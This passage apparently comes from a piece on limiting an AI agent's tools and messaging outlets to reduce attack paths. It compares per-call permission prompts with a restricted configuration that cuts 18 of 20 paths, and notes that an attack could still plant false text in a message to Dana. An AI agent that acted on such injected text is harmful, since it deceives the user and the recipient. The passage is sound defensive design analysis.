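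Asking before every call would produce seven prompts but leave all 20 paths in place. The limited configuration removes 18 paths and adds one prompt. Both remaining paths lead to Dana, so a successful attack could still put false or unwanted text in the message, and the user would have to notice it.

The limits become more noticeable when the user asks for something else. If they next want to email the builder for a receipt, the host has to add a mail tool that can send only to the builder's address. That makes two outlets and four paths, and the user sees a second prompt. If the host chooses the wrong tools or can't tell which address the user means, it has to ask or leave the job unfinished.
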